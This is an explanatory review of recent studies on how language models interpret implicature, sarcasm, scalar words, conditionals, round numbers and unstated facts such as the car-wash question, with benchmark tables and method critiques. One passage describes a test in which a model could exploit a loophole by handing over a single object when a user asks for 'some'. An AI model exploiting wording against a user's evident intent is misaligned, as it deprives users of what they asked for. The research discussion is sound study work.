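Two studies from 2026 report the literal share. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, tested five models whose weights are public, in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote the 578 items. Some were multiple-choice questions with four options, including the literal meaning wherever possible. Others gave a passage and a statement, and asked whether the passage implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The rest tested translation. These are the models' average scores across languages and topics, some of them calculated here from the detailed results:

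| Model | Parameters | Multiple choice | Implied, contradicted or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 86% | 43% |
| Sarvam | 105 billion | 77% | 43% |
| Command A | 111 billion | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 67% | 47% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 51% | 35% |

When the models chose a wrong option, they chose the literal one 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. The models got about 29 in every 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, so they answered roughly 17 in every 100 literally, if the share was the same for questions without a clear literal option.

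The comparison with chance assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. Literal options tend to repeat the speaker's words, so they may attract anyone who is unsure. Singh and colleagues report no human scores for the multiple-choice questions, so we can't tell whether people who got them wrong would have chosen the literal option less often than the models did.

Some of the errors seem to come from missing cultural knowledge, which careful reading can't replace, as with the mooncakes of Fuzhou. In a Tamil example, a mother tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go", a traditional way of inviting them to stay and eat. All five models missed this, but only two chose the literal option, that she told them to wash their hands. The other three chose the option that she was telling them to go home and eat. Those answers connect wet hands with a meal, but apparently not with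 the custom of inviting guests to stay for one.

Other examples require less local knowledge. In Punjabi, an aunt greets a latecomer with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", and all five models took this as a sincere welcome. In Hindi, a woman answers an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try", a common way to decline politely, and models predicted that she would come. The sarcastic welcome is the best evidence here that models read literally, because a listener can recognize the sarcasm knowing little more than that the person is late.

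The statements are weaker evidence. When a passage contradicted a statement, the models answered "implied" 53.8 per cent of the time and "contradicted" only 23.1 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues attribute this to literal reading, but a general tendency to answer "implied" would produce the same result. Always answering "contradicted" would have scored higher than all five models, because it was the correct answer 57.5 per cent of the time.

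Some of the answers marked correct are also debatable. When a Punjabi aunt says "You look quite thin", she is expressing concern, so the statement that she was mocking the speaker's health is marked as a contradiction. Four of the models answered "neither", which seems a cautious answer when her tone is uncertain.

The task was also harder because the Indian languages were written in Latin letters, as people often type them. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 70.6 to 76.5 per cent when they were written in their original scripts.

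### Sitcoms in English and Chinese

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, provide the human comparison missing for the Indian languages. They took the short stories Hu and colleagues used, adapted them into Chinese, and added 60 questions in each language about longer dialogues. The English dialogues came from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese ones from *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language answered its 60 dialogue questions.

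| | Stories, English | Stories, Chinese | Dialogues, English | Dialogues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88% | 89% | 71% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 82% | 51% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 72% | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 67% | 41% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 47% | 35% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 38% | 33% | 29% |
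| People | – | – | 77% | 83% |

On the stories, the models gave literal answers almost equally often in English and Chinese, about 617 and 597 times out of 3,000 answers in each language, or roughly 20 per cent. Literal answers made up a larger share of the errors in English, 78.92 per cent compared with 65.95 per cent in Chinese, averaged over six kinds of question. The share was lower in Chinese because the models made more mistakes of other kinds, 344 compared with 188 in English.

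Gemini made only 6 errors in 375 answers about the English stories, and all 6 were literal. Its literal share was therefore 100 per cent, even though fewer than 2 per cent of its answers were literal.

The dialogues allow a comparison with people. These figures, calculated here from the accuracy scores and the types of error, show how many answers in 100 were wrong and how many were literal:

| | English: wrong | English: literal | Chinese: wrong | Chinese: literal |
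|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| Average of the eight models | 50 | 26 | 52 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 4 | 10 | About 2 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that models' errors are more often literal than people's. This was true of humour, irony and broken maxims in both English and Chinese, though the size of the difference varied. For Chinese irony, 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15 per cent of people's. For English replies that broke a maxim, the figures were 65 and 60 per cent. Because the models also made more errors, they gave about three times as many literal answers as people did in English and ten times as many in Chinese.

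But this average covers mostly small or older models. Gemini gave no more literal answers than people did. It was more accurate than people on five of the six sets of dialogues and one point less accurate on the sixth, the Chinese replies that broke a maxim.

Gemini's lead over people is uncertain. Each set had only 20 questions, and the human scores come from ten students per language, all from one university. The scripts may also have been in Gemini's training data, since the English transcripts are online. The correct ending to each joke is the one from the show, and the researchers changed the characters' names but kept most of the wording. However, they turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that had it, so Gemini might do better in normal use.

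Prompting the models to reason had mixed effects. On the English stories, asking them to think step by step raised the share of errors that were literal from 79 to 80 per cent, and the models still gave about 20 literal answers in 100. Asking what the speaker thought or intended reduced literal answers to about 17 in 100 but made other errors slightly more common.

*PILAPS* also includes the yes-or-no exchanges that Ruis and colleagues used, and some newer models still do poorly on them. In English, Gemini got 86 per cent right, about the same as people in the earlier study. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 66 per cent, well below GPT-4's 82 per cent on a similar version three years earlier. DeepSeek scored 88 per cent on the stories, so a high score on one test of implied meaning doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

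A third study from 2026, *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, did include a recent reasoning model. People recognised 91 per cent of the implicatures in invented conversations and 78 per cent of those in real ones. The best model on the invented conversations was GPT-5.4 Thinking, with 81 per cent, and the best on the real ones was Llama 3.3 70B, with 60 per cent. Without the share of literal answers, these scores don't show how the models went wrong, but they suggest that reasoning models had not closed the gap with people.

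None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. *VakyArth* and *PILAPS* tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the only closed model either tested was Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their averages are therefore poor estimates of how literally the best current chatbots read.

### Choosing from a list and holding a conversation

Nearly all these results come from multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to recognise the implied meaning. Yue and colleagues also had five models explain 32 of the sitcom lines in their own words, and linguistics students rated how reasonable the explanations were, apparently out of 5. CausalLM, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered 78.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its explanations averaged only 2.33. GPT-3.5 answered only 55 per cent correctly, but its explanations averaged 3.17. GPT-4 scored highest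 on both tasks.

The free explanations also contained mistakes that matched neither the literal text nor the implied meaning. In one scene, a woman mocks her drunken brother by asking whether he can't drink a thousand ounces in one gulp. The model OpenBuddy explained that his drinking had become a habit and that she had accepted it.

A list of possible answers can also give the answer away. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the words of their stories but left the questions and options intact, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, so they must often have chosen from the vocabulary alone. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* applied a stricter check by having models guess the implied belief without seeing the remark that implied it. The models did moderately well on the invented conversations, and two of them got every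 item about "some" right. A high score on such items is not evidence that a model understood the remark.

The wording of a question, such as "What might she be trying to convey?", may also hint that the speaker means more than she says. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) went further and explained to GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash that speakers convey hidden meanings, then asked them to choose between two interpretations. Listeners in real conversations don't usually get such an explanation.

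Kang found that these models came closer to human accuracy (92.1 per cent) than two models tested by log-probability scoring. But those two, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, were much older, which may explain the difference better than the scoring method does. Cho's comparison of test formats is more informative because it used the same models throughout. Kang's test does guard against over-reading, because the literal answer was correct for many items.

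Lists of answer options can also make models look worse than they are. Test designers deliberately include a wrong literal option that repeats the speaker's words, and Cao and colleagues suggest that this overlap may lead models to choose it when they are unsure. In conversation, nobody presents a chatbot with the option that Wei left home on skates. The chatbot could also ask what the speaker meant, which none of the lists allow.

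A more realistic test would have the model continue the conversation. After Juan says "I have to work", a model writing Esther's next line could have her say that it's a pity, or that she'll see him on Friday. The second reply would show that the model had missed the refusal, without any question drawing attention to it. The test could also include replies that imply more than yes or no. Ruis and colleagues give the example of someone who asks to borrow a stapler and hears, "Here's the key to my office." The reply implies that she may use the stapler, that it is in the office and that the office is locked. A model that inferred all three would have her go to the office with the key, while one that inferred only the permission might have her ask where the stapler is.

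## When "some", "if" and round numbers mean more than they say

The reply "I wore gloves" means "no" only because of the question before it. Other implicatures come with particular words and arise in almost any conversation. If a teacher says that some students passed, listeners conclude that others failed. "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" suggests that the speaker won't pay otherwise, and "It cost $50" usually means about $50.

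A model could get many of these inferences right with a fixed rule, such as always reading "some" as "some but not all". But context can cancel any of them, and a model following the rule would then add a meaning that wasn't implied. A model that always reads literally would miss the meanings that were. To distinguish real understanding from either habit, a test needs cases where the inference should arise and cases where it shouldn't.

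### From "some" to "not all"

Literally, "some" means at least one and possibly all, so "Some students passed" is true even if everyone passed. But a speaker who knew that everyone passed would normally say "all", so listeners tend to infer "not all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" form a scale, and choosing the weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply. Similarly, "or" often suggests "not both".

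The inference depends on what the speaker knows. A teacher who has marked only half the papers can say that some students passed without suggesting that anyone failed. The inference also varies from word to word, and Cho warns that testing only "some" and "all" may make models look better than they are.

The Rational Speech Acts model turns this reasoning into arithmetic. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, describe its basic form. A literal listener only rules out situations in which the words would be false. A speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the truth. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the words the speaker chose. If all the words cost the speaker equal effort,

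speaker(words | situation) ∝ literal listener(situation | words)

pragmatic listener(situation | words) ∝ speaker(words | situation) × P(situation).

Suppose that either all the students passed or only some did, and that the two are equally likely. The speaker knows which is true and can say only "some" or "all".

| | Only some passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener who hears "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
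| Literal listener who hears "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the speaker says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener who hears "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

When only some passed, "all" would be false, so the speaker always says "some". When all passed, the literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 1/2 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all", so the speaker says "some" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. After hearing "some", the pragmatic listener compares 1 × 1/2 for "not all" with 1/3 × 1/2 for "all". The first is three times the second, so the listener assigns a probability of 3/4 to "not all" and 1/4 to "all".

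The result depends on what the listener believed beforehand. If the exam was easy and the listener was already 90 per cent sure that everyone had passed, the same steps raise the probability of "not all" from 10 per cent to only 19. A rule that always turns "some" into "not all" would not account for this prior belief.

### ChatGPT in 2023, and a claim of decline

The February 2023 version of ChatGPT seemed to follow fixed rules, which differed from word to word. In three preregistered experiments (with the analysis planned in advance), researchers gave it tasks that people had done in earlier studies.

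In one scenario, the reader belongs to a poetry club and is told either that "some people" loved their poem or that "some people" hated it. A tactful friend might say "some" when everyone hated it. Accordingly, 83 per cent of people ruled out that everyone had loved the poem, but only 58 per cent ruled out that everyone had hated it. ChatGPT ruled out both every time.

ChatGPT always strengthened "some", but it almost never strengthened "or" to mean "one but not both". In the test story, Julie and Karin search a beach, and Julie finds a crab and a starfish. Karin then tells their mother that Julie found "a crab or a starfish". People called this false 67 per cent of the time if the mother had asked what Julie found, and 41 per cent if she had asked who found a crab or a starfish. ChatGPT called it true more than 99 per cent of the time in both cases.

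*Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a workshop abstract from 2025, reports similar experiments with newer models and concludes that pragmatic ability has declined. Its main evidence is a task in which models judge statements that are true but misleading, with or without an instruction to read literally. The instruction lowered GPT-3.5's rate of "false" answers by about 3 per cent, compared with 1.5 for GPT-4o, 1 for Claude Opus 4 and none for GPT-4.1. The abstract gives no sample sizes or margins of error. A drop of the same size in the 2023 version of this task, from 81 to 78 per cent, was not statistically significant.

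The abstract's other results don't support a decline either. When the mother's question made "or" matter, GPT-4.1's answers changed by 24.6 per cent, close to the 26 points for people, while GPT-3.5's changed by about 3. No model adjusted to whether the news was flattering. The discussion also lists GPT-4o as succeeding on the "or" task, although in the results it showed no sensitivity there. The abstract is some evidence that the models were rigid, but not that they were getting worse.

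### Thinking for longer

A better way to look for change is to keep the model the same and alter one thing. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how much reasoning a model did before it answered. The study gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made the interpretation of "some", "or", or both more literal. Four models moved the other way, one shifted in only one question format, and five showed no significant change.

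| Effect of more thinking, in percentage points | "Not all" from "some" | "Not both" from "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28 | −36 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51 | −47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −31 | −25 |
| GPT-5 | −21 | −19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +9 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +17 | +4 |

The researchers also cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at various points and made it answer. With no reasoning, it inferred "not all", the ordinary reading, 36 per cent of the time. This rose to 52 per cent after 128 tokens of reasoning, but further reasoning reduced it to 1 per cent by the end.

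Thinking made the models more literal only in some cases. It improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect replies and by 10.7 points on figurative language. The models seem to become more literal with words that also have a strict meaning in logic. A model trained to reason carefully may treat these words as a logic problem.

The test sentences had no context, so a literal reading is unusual but not wrong. The question format also mattered. Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 infer more from these words in yes-or-no questions (by 19 points), but less when it chose whether a statement followed, might be true or had to be false (by 10 points). Much of the 19-point rise came from a greater tendency to answer "yes". In the other format, asking what "follows" may encourage strict logic.

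Scenarios that specify what the speaker knows are more revealing, because they make one reading better than the other. Kou and colleagues wrote some in which the speaker had checked every object and others in which the speaker had checked only part of the set. Annotators judged a sample of them and found "some" misleading in every full-check scenario, where what the speaker said of some objects was true of all of them, and fine in every partial-check one. Most models made little use of the speaker's knowledge. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's rate of inferring "not all" differed by only 4 points between the two kinds of scenario. Only gpt-oss-120b used that knowledge well, with a gap of 84 points at low effort, but the gap fell to 62.5 points at high effort.

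A model can also choose a literal response even when it understands the implied meaning. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), a model must keep as many objects as possible but also comply when a user asks for "some" of them. It could exploit the wording by handing over exactly one, so the test separately measures whether it understood what the user wanted.

### Lawns and pizza

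In classical logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" leaves open what happens if he doesn't mow it, and he might earn the money by cooking dinner instead. Listeners usually take such sentences to mean "only if" as well, which linguists call conditional perfection.

"If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" has the same grammar, but people understand that the pizza is there whether or not the listener is hungry. Linguists call this a biscuit conditional, after J. L. Austin's example "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them." To tell the two kinds apart, a reader needs to know that mowing a lawn can earn money and that hunger doesn't affect what's in the oven.

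Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Each item gave a short context, an irrelevant detail and a conditional, then asked whether the second half of the conditional was true. In the critical items, the "if" part was false. For example, Mary said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50. In the control items, the "if" part was true and the context settled the answer.

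Each language had 54 items, and half were biscuit conditionals. A third of the items in each half were critical. The 313 people included in the analysis each saw a third of the items in their language, while the 25 models, tested in October and November 2025, received all of the items. Both people and models answered in their own words.

The models did about as well as people on the control items but much worse on the critical ones. People gave the "only if" answer to more than 88 per cent of the critical questions like the one about the lawn. They gave the biscuit answer, that there is pizza whether or not John is hungry, only 57 per cent of the time. An earlier study found similar rates, 82 and 58 per cent. So even people are far from consistent on biscuit conditionals, at least in items like these, where Mary talks about John's hunger without offering him the pizza directly.

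Twenty of the models followed one of two fixed strategies:

| Reading of "if" | Did Paul get €50? | Is there pizza? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, by the rules of logic | Can't tell | Can't tell | GPT-5, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.6, Sonar Reasoning Pro, Virtuoso Large |
| Always "only if" | No | No | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4o-mini, OLMo 2 32B, Mistral 7B, Nemotron Nano 9B |
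| Depends on the subject | No | Yes | None consistently |

Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97 per cent of the critical questions like the one about the lawn and 17 per cent of those like the one about pizza. Of the five models not in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 gave variable answers, and the small, old DistilBERT got none of the critical questions right. Falcon 7B got 47 per cent of the critical biscuit questions right but tended to answer yes to every question.

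Morosi and colleagues say that the twelve literal models treated a conditional as automatically true when its "if" part was false, but that doesn't show whether Paul got the money. The strictly literal answer is "can't tell", which counted as a failure for both kinds of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fit this pattern, since it seldom gave the "no" that the researchers wanted on the lawn type (11 per cent) or the "yes" they wanted on the pizza type (3 per cent). "Can't tell" is a logically sound answer about Paul, particularly as the question asks what is true "based on what Mary says". It is much less helpful about the pizza, which Mary presumably mentioned because it exists.

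The researchers propose that models have a "decontextualization bias", a tendency to rely on the form or literal meaning of a text without fully using its context. They attribute it to learning language without contact with the world. The name fits both strategies in the table, because both ignore what the sentence is about. But the researchers also describe the bias as a preference for literal readings, which fits only the twelve literal models. The eight "only if" models read too much into the sentence, as when they concluded from John's lack of hunger that there was no pizza.

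Accuracy did not depend reliably on whether a model was open or closed, on its architecture, or on whether it was a reasoning model. The last comparison is weak, partly because it wrongly counts GPT-4o-mini as a reasoning model. It also compares different models, so it doesn't contradict Kou and colleagues' finding that thinking changes how a single model interprets text.

### Kettles that cost $10,000

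A friend who says an electric kettle cost $10,000 is exaggerating, though a watch could cost that much. Tsvilodub and colleagues extend the Rational Speech Acts model to such cases by letting the speaker aim to convey the price, a feeling about it, or both. The kettle almost certainly didn't cost $10,000, but a price that high would be annoying. The listener therefore infers that the speaker only wants to express annoyance, and that the kettle was expensive but cost far less than $10,000.

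Round numbers can also be less exact than they look. "It cost $50" usually means roughly $50, while "It cost $48" means exactly $48. Linguists call this looseness a pragmatic halo.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on buyers' statements about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops. Given each statement, the models estimated how likely each of 16 possible prices was to be the true one. Their estimates correlated only moderately with those of people in an earlier experiment (0.37 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the models tended to take exaggerations literally. Only Claude consistently treated higher stated prices as more likely to be exaggerations.

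The models also interpreted round numbers more exactly than precise ones, the reverse of the halo effect in people. Literal reading can't explain this, because a literal reader would interpret "$50" and "$51" equally exactly.

When asked directly how likely various prices were, the models agreed closely with people (0.89 to 0.93), so they did not lack knowledge of prices either. The researchers then put each model's price estimates, and its estimates of when people find a price expensive, into the Rational Speech Acts formula. The results correlated above 0.9 with human interpretations. Part of this agreement comes from two settings that the researchers tuned to the human data, but the models' knowledge was clearly good enough to support better answers. They did not use it, just as GPT-4o did not use the relevant facts it had about the positions of German parties.

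A worked example that gave the full reasoning about a $1,000 toaster raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. An example that considered only what toasters normally cost raised them to between 0.60 and 0.77. Apparently, prompting the models to consider ordinary prices helped more than showing them how to reason about speakers' goals.

The test covered only three models, all old by late-2026 standards. It also asked for numerical probabilities, which may understate a model's comprehension. Gemini's ratings, for example, clustered near the two ends of the scale, which could lower their correlation with people's ratings even where they favoured the right reading.

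### When the speaker takes it back

A speaker can cancel a scalar implicature by adding a few words, as in "Some students passed. In fact, they all did." A listener who still believes "not all" after this is following a rule and ignoring the speaker. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that cancels or weakens it. In one example, from a recorded phone call, a speaker complains that some places "really nail them for tax", and the added remark is that they probably all do it now.

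For "some", this is a better test than recognising the implicature, which some models could guess without seeing the sentence.

The researchers counted a cancellation as recognised if a model gave the implicature a lower probability after the second remark. By this measure, people recognised 92 per cent of cancellations in real conversations, Qwen3-32B with thinking 84 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Thinking only 36 per cent. But if a model never drew the implicature, its probability may have had no room to fall. This particularly affects the GPT models, whose probabilities the researchers estimated from ten sampled answers. If all ten rejected the implicature before the second remark, the estimate could not fall.

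It is fairer to ask how many of the implicatures a reader drew it then weakened. These counts are calculated from the published accuracy scores:

| | "Some" | Newspaper articles | Invented conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46 of 46 | 28 of 28 | 130 of 131 | 36 of 39 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 37 of 38 | 25 of 26 | 110 of 116 | 17 of 22 |
| Qwen3-32B Thinking | 42 of 43 | 26 of 28 | 110 of 111 | 20 of 21 |

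Both models nearly always weakened an implicature once they had drawn it, except for GPT-5.4 in real conversations. The measure of weakening is lenient, because even a tiny fall in probability counts. In real conversations, both models mainly had difficulty drawing the implicature at all, and they drew it for fewer than half of the 50 items.

Kou and colleagues repeated part of this test with Qwen3-8B and varied how much it thought:

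| Qwen3-8B, items with "some" | Inferred "not all" | Recognised the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 100% | 46% |
| At most 512 tokens | 90% | 86% |
| As long as it chose | 65% | 94% |

Without thinking, the model always read "some" as "some but not all", and often kept that reading when the speaker took the implicature back. With unlimited thinking, it caught nearly every cancellation but missed a third of the implicatures. Brief thinking gave the best balance, so reasoning does not have to make the model more literal.

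## Facts left unsaid because everyone knows them

Speakers leave out most of the facts a listener needs, because the listener already knows them. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk, even though the car had to be at the car wash to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test by the company Opper AI in which only 5 of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

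The message includes a goal (a clean car) and a cue (the short distance) but leaves out the requirement that the car be at the car wash. "Walk" is a sensible reply to the distance, but it defeats the goal.

It's hard to call this reply literal, because the user stated the purpose of the trip. The user wasn't hinting at anything either. The reader only has to supply a fact, as with Sally's wet hair and the rain. Unlike the festival customs of Fuzhou, this fact is so common that every model must have encountered it. But the wording does encourage the mistake, because people seldom ask "walk or drive?" unless both would work. A reader who assumes the speaker is being sensible therefore has some reason to treat walking as an option.

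The question resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In that problem, a reasoning system must work out what an action leaves unchanged without going through every fact in the world. Here, it must work out that walking to the car wash leaves the car at home.

### Getting one model to say "drive"

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) changed the distance to 100 metres and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

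| Instructions given with the question | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus a reasoning template | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, template and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Adviser, template, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The template, which came from job interview advice, had the model set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. When given the template without added facts, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

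Telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped much less than making it write down the goal, so a lack of information was not the main problem. In 19 of the 20 trials without instructions, the model corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Jo acknowledges that this question gives away the answer, but the corrections show that, once prompted, the model could use the fact that the car had to be at the car wash. In about a tenth of the failures, the model mentioned this fact and recommended walking anyway.

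Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short template prompt alone, the model recommended driving in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. Jo also put the template inside a working interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. There the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

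According to Jo, instructions in the long prompt such as "Lead with specifics" made the model answer before it reasoned. In one separate trial with the same product, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", but after working through the template, it concluded that the car had to be there and recommended driving. GPT-4 had a similar problem with yes-or-no questions in 2023, giving an answer first and then defending it.

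The explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways. It also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and Jo did not remove the instructions one at a time. Jo also did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question with no instructions. The newer model might have said "drive" without the template, in which case the perfect score is weak evidence of the template's effect, and the long prompt hurt performance more than it seems.

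### What a correct answer proves

A model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account. Its training data may include the question, which thousands of people discussed online, or the model may be biased towards driving. To distinguish these explanations from understanding, a tester has to ask other questions, including some where the right answer is "walk".

Li and colleagues began by changing only the distance. They gave seven open models the car wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For each distance *d*, they calculated

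score(*d*) = log P("walk") − log P("drive"),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance, because 10 metres is as bad a reason to leave the car behind as 10 kilometres.

No model behaved like that. In all seven, the car wash scores followed the same falling curve as the coffee scores, moved towards driving by a roughly constant amount:

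score for the car wash ≈ score for coffee − shift.

So the models took some account of the car, but only as one consideration to weigh against the distance. Six of them recommended walking for short trips and recommended driving only once the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash throughout. Even for coffee 10 metres away, though, it scored only 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. Its average shift of 2.5 towards driving lowers that to −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving. It gave the right answer because its preference for walking was weak, and anyone who tested it only on the car wash would have credited it with understanding.

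This is good evidence that the number leads the models to their answer, because nothing else in the question changed. However, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of an immediate answer, so the result only covers how the models answer without reasoning first.

Their other main test let models answer normally. It consists of 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit removes the unstated requirement. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs for which at least four of them agreed on each answer. Ten models then answered each version seven times. The table gives five of them, with the share of answers that chose the more demanding option, such as taking the car:

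| | When the requirement applied | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, since the same judgements decided which pairs stayed in the test. Even so, all ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was, which goes against the idea that models generally ignore what everyone knows. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in almost a fifth of the other cases it over-read, acting as if there were one.

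The car wash is an especially hard case. When a task required bringing something along, the models chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of requirement, such as a service that isn't on offer. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they said "drive" only 46 per cent of the time.

The pairs also cast doubt on prompts that seem to fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by 4 percentage points. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 choose the demanding option 31 points more often when it was unnecessary, but barely changed its choices when the requirement applied. Jo's trials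 had no version in which walking was right, so they can't rule out that the template merely pushed the model towards driving, although the way the model described the task suggests that the template did more than that.

### Carrying sand in a funnel

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, use the term "salience bias" for a model's tendency to start calculating from conspicuous details, especially numbers, and overlook what the task requires. Their test, from July 2026, has 1,145 questions about tasks that can't be done. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and what the trips will cost. The task is impossible because the worker has to use an open funnel, and the sand would run out of the bottom.

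In 195 of the questions, as in this one, a tool lacks a property the task needs. In 164, the setting stops something from working, such as a lighter under water. Another 301 involve impossible timing or biology, and 485 involve a substitute that the rules don't allow, such as amusement-park tokens at a supermarket checkout. Each question contains an average of six distracting numbers.

Experts wrote the first scenarios, and language models rewrote them and generated more. Automated checks made sure that the task was still impossible, that no ordinary part of it could be answered separately, and that the wording sounded natural. Then four strong models tried the questions. A question could go into the test if a model failed it, but if the model spotted the problem, the pipeline rewrote the question to hide the problem better.

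The scores are therefore not failure rates for everyday use, as Wu and colleagues point out. All four of the models that helped to select the questions were also among the twelve tested, which may have lowered their scores compared with the rest. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of replies that went along with the task among those that had noticed the problem early:

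| | Pointed out the problem and stopped | Noticed it early but went along | Went along after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 40% |
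| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% | 70% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

GLM-5.1 identified the problem early in about 71 per cent of its replies, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (68 per cent), but scored half as well because it usually carried on with the calculation. Much of the score therefore depends on whether a model stops, rather than on whether it identifies the unstated fact. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86 per cent of the time after identifying the problem, but their calculation leaves out the replies in which it identified the problem and refused.

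The researchers argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they returned to cases in which four of the models had detected the problem but gone along with it, and asked about the fact without the story. The models judged it correctly in 90 to 97 per cent of these cases. This is weaker support than the percentages suggest, because the test covers only cases in which the models had already detected a problem. It leaves out the replies that contained no objection, where lack of knowledge was a more serious possibility.

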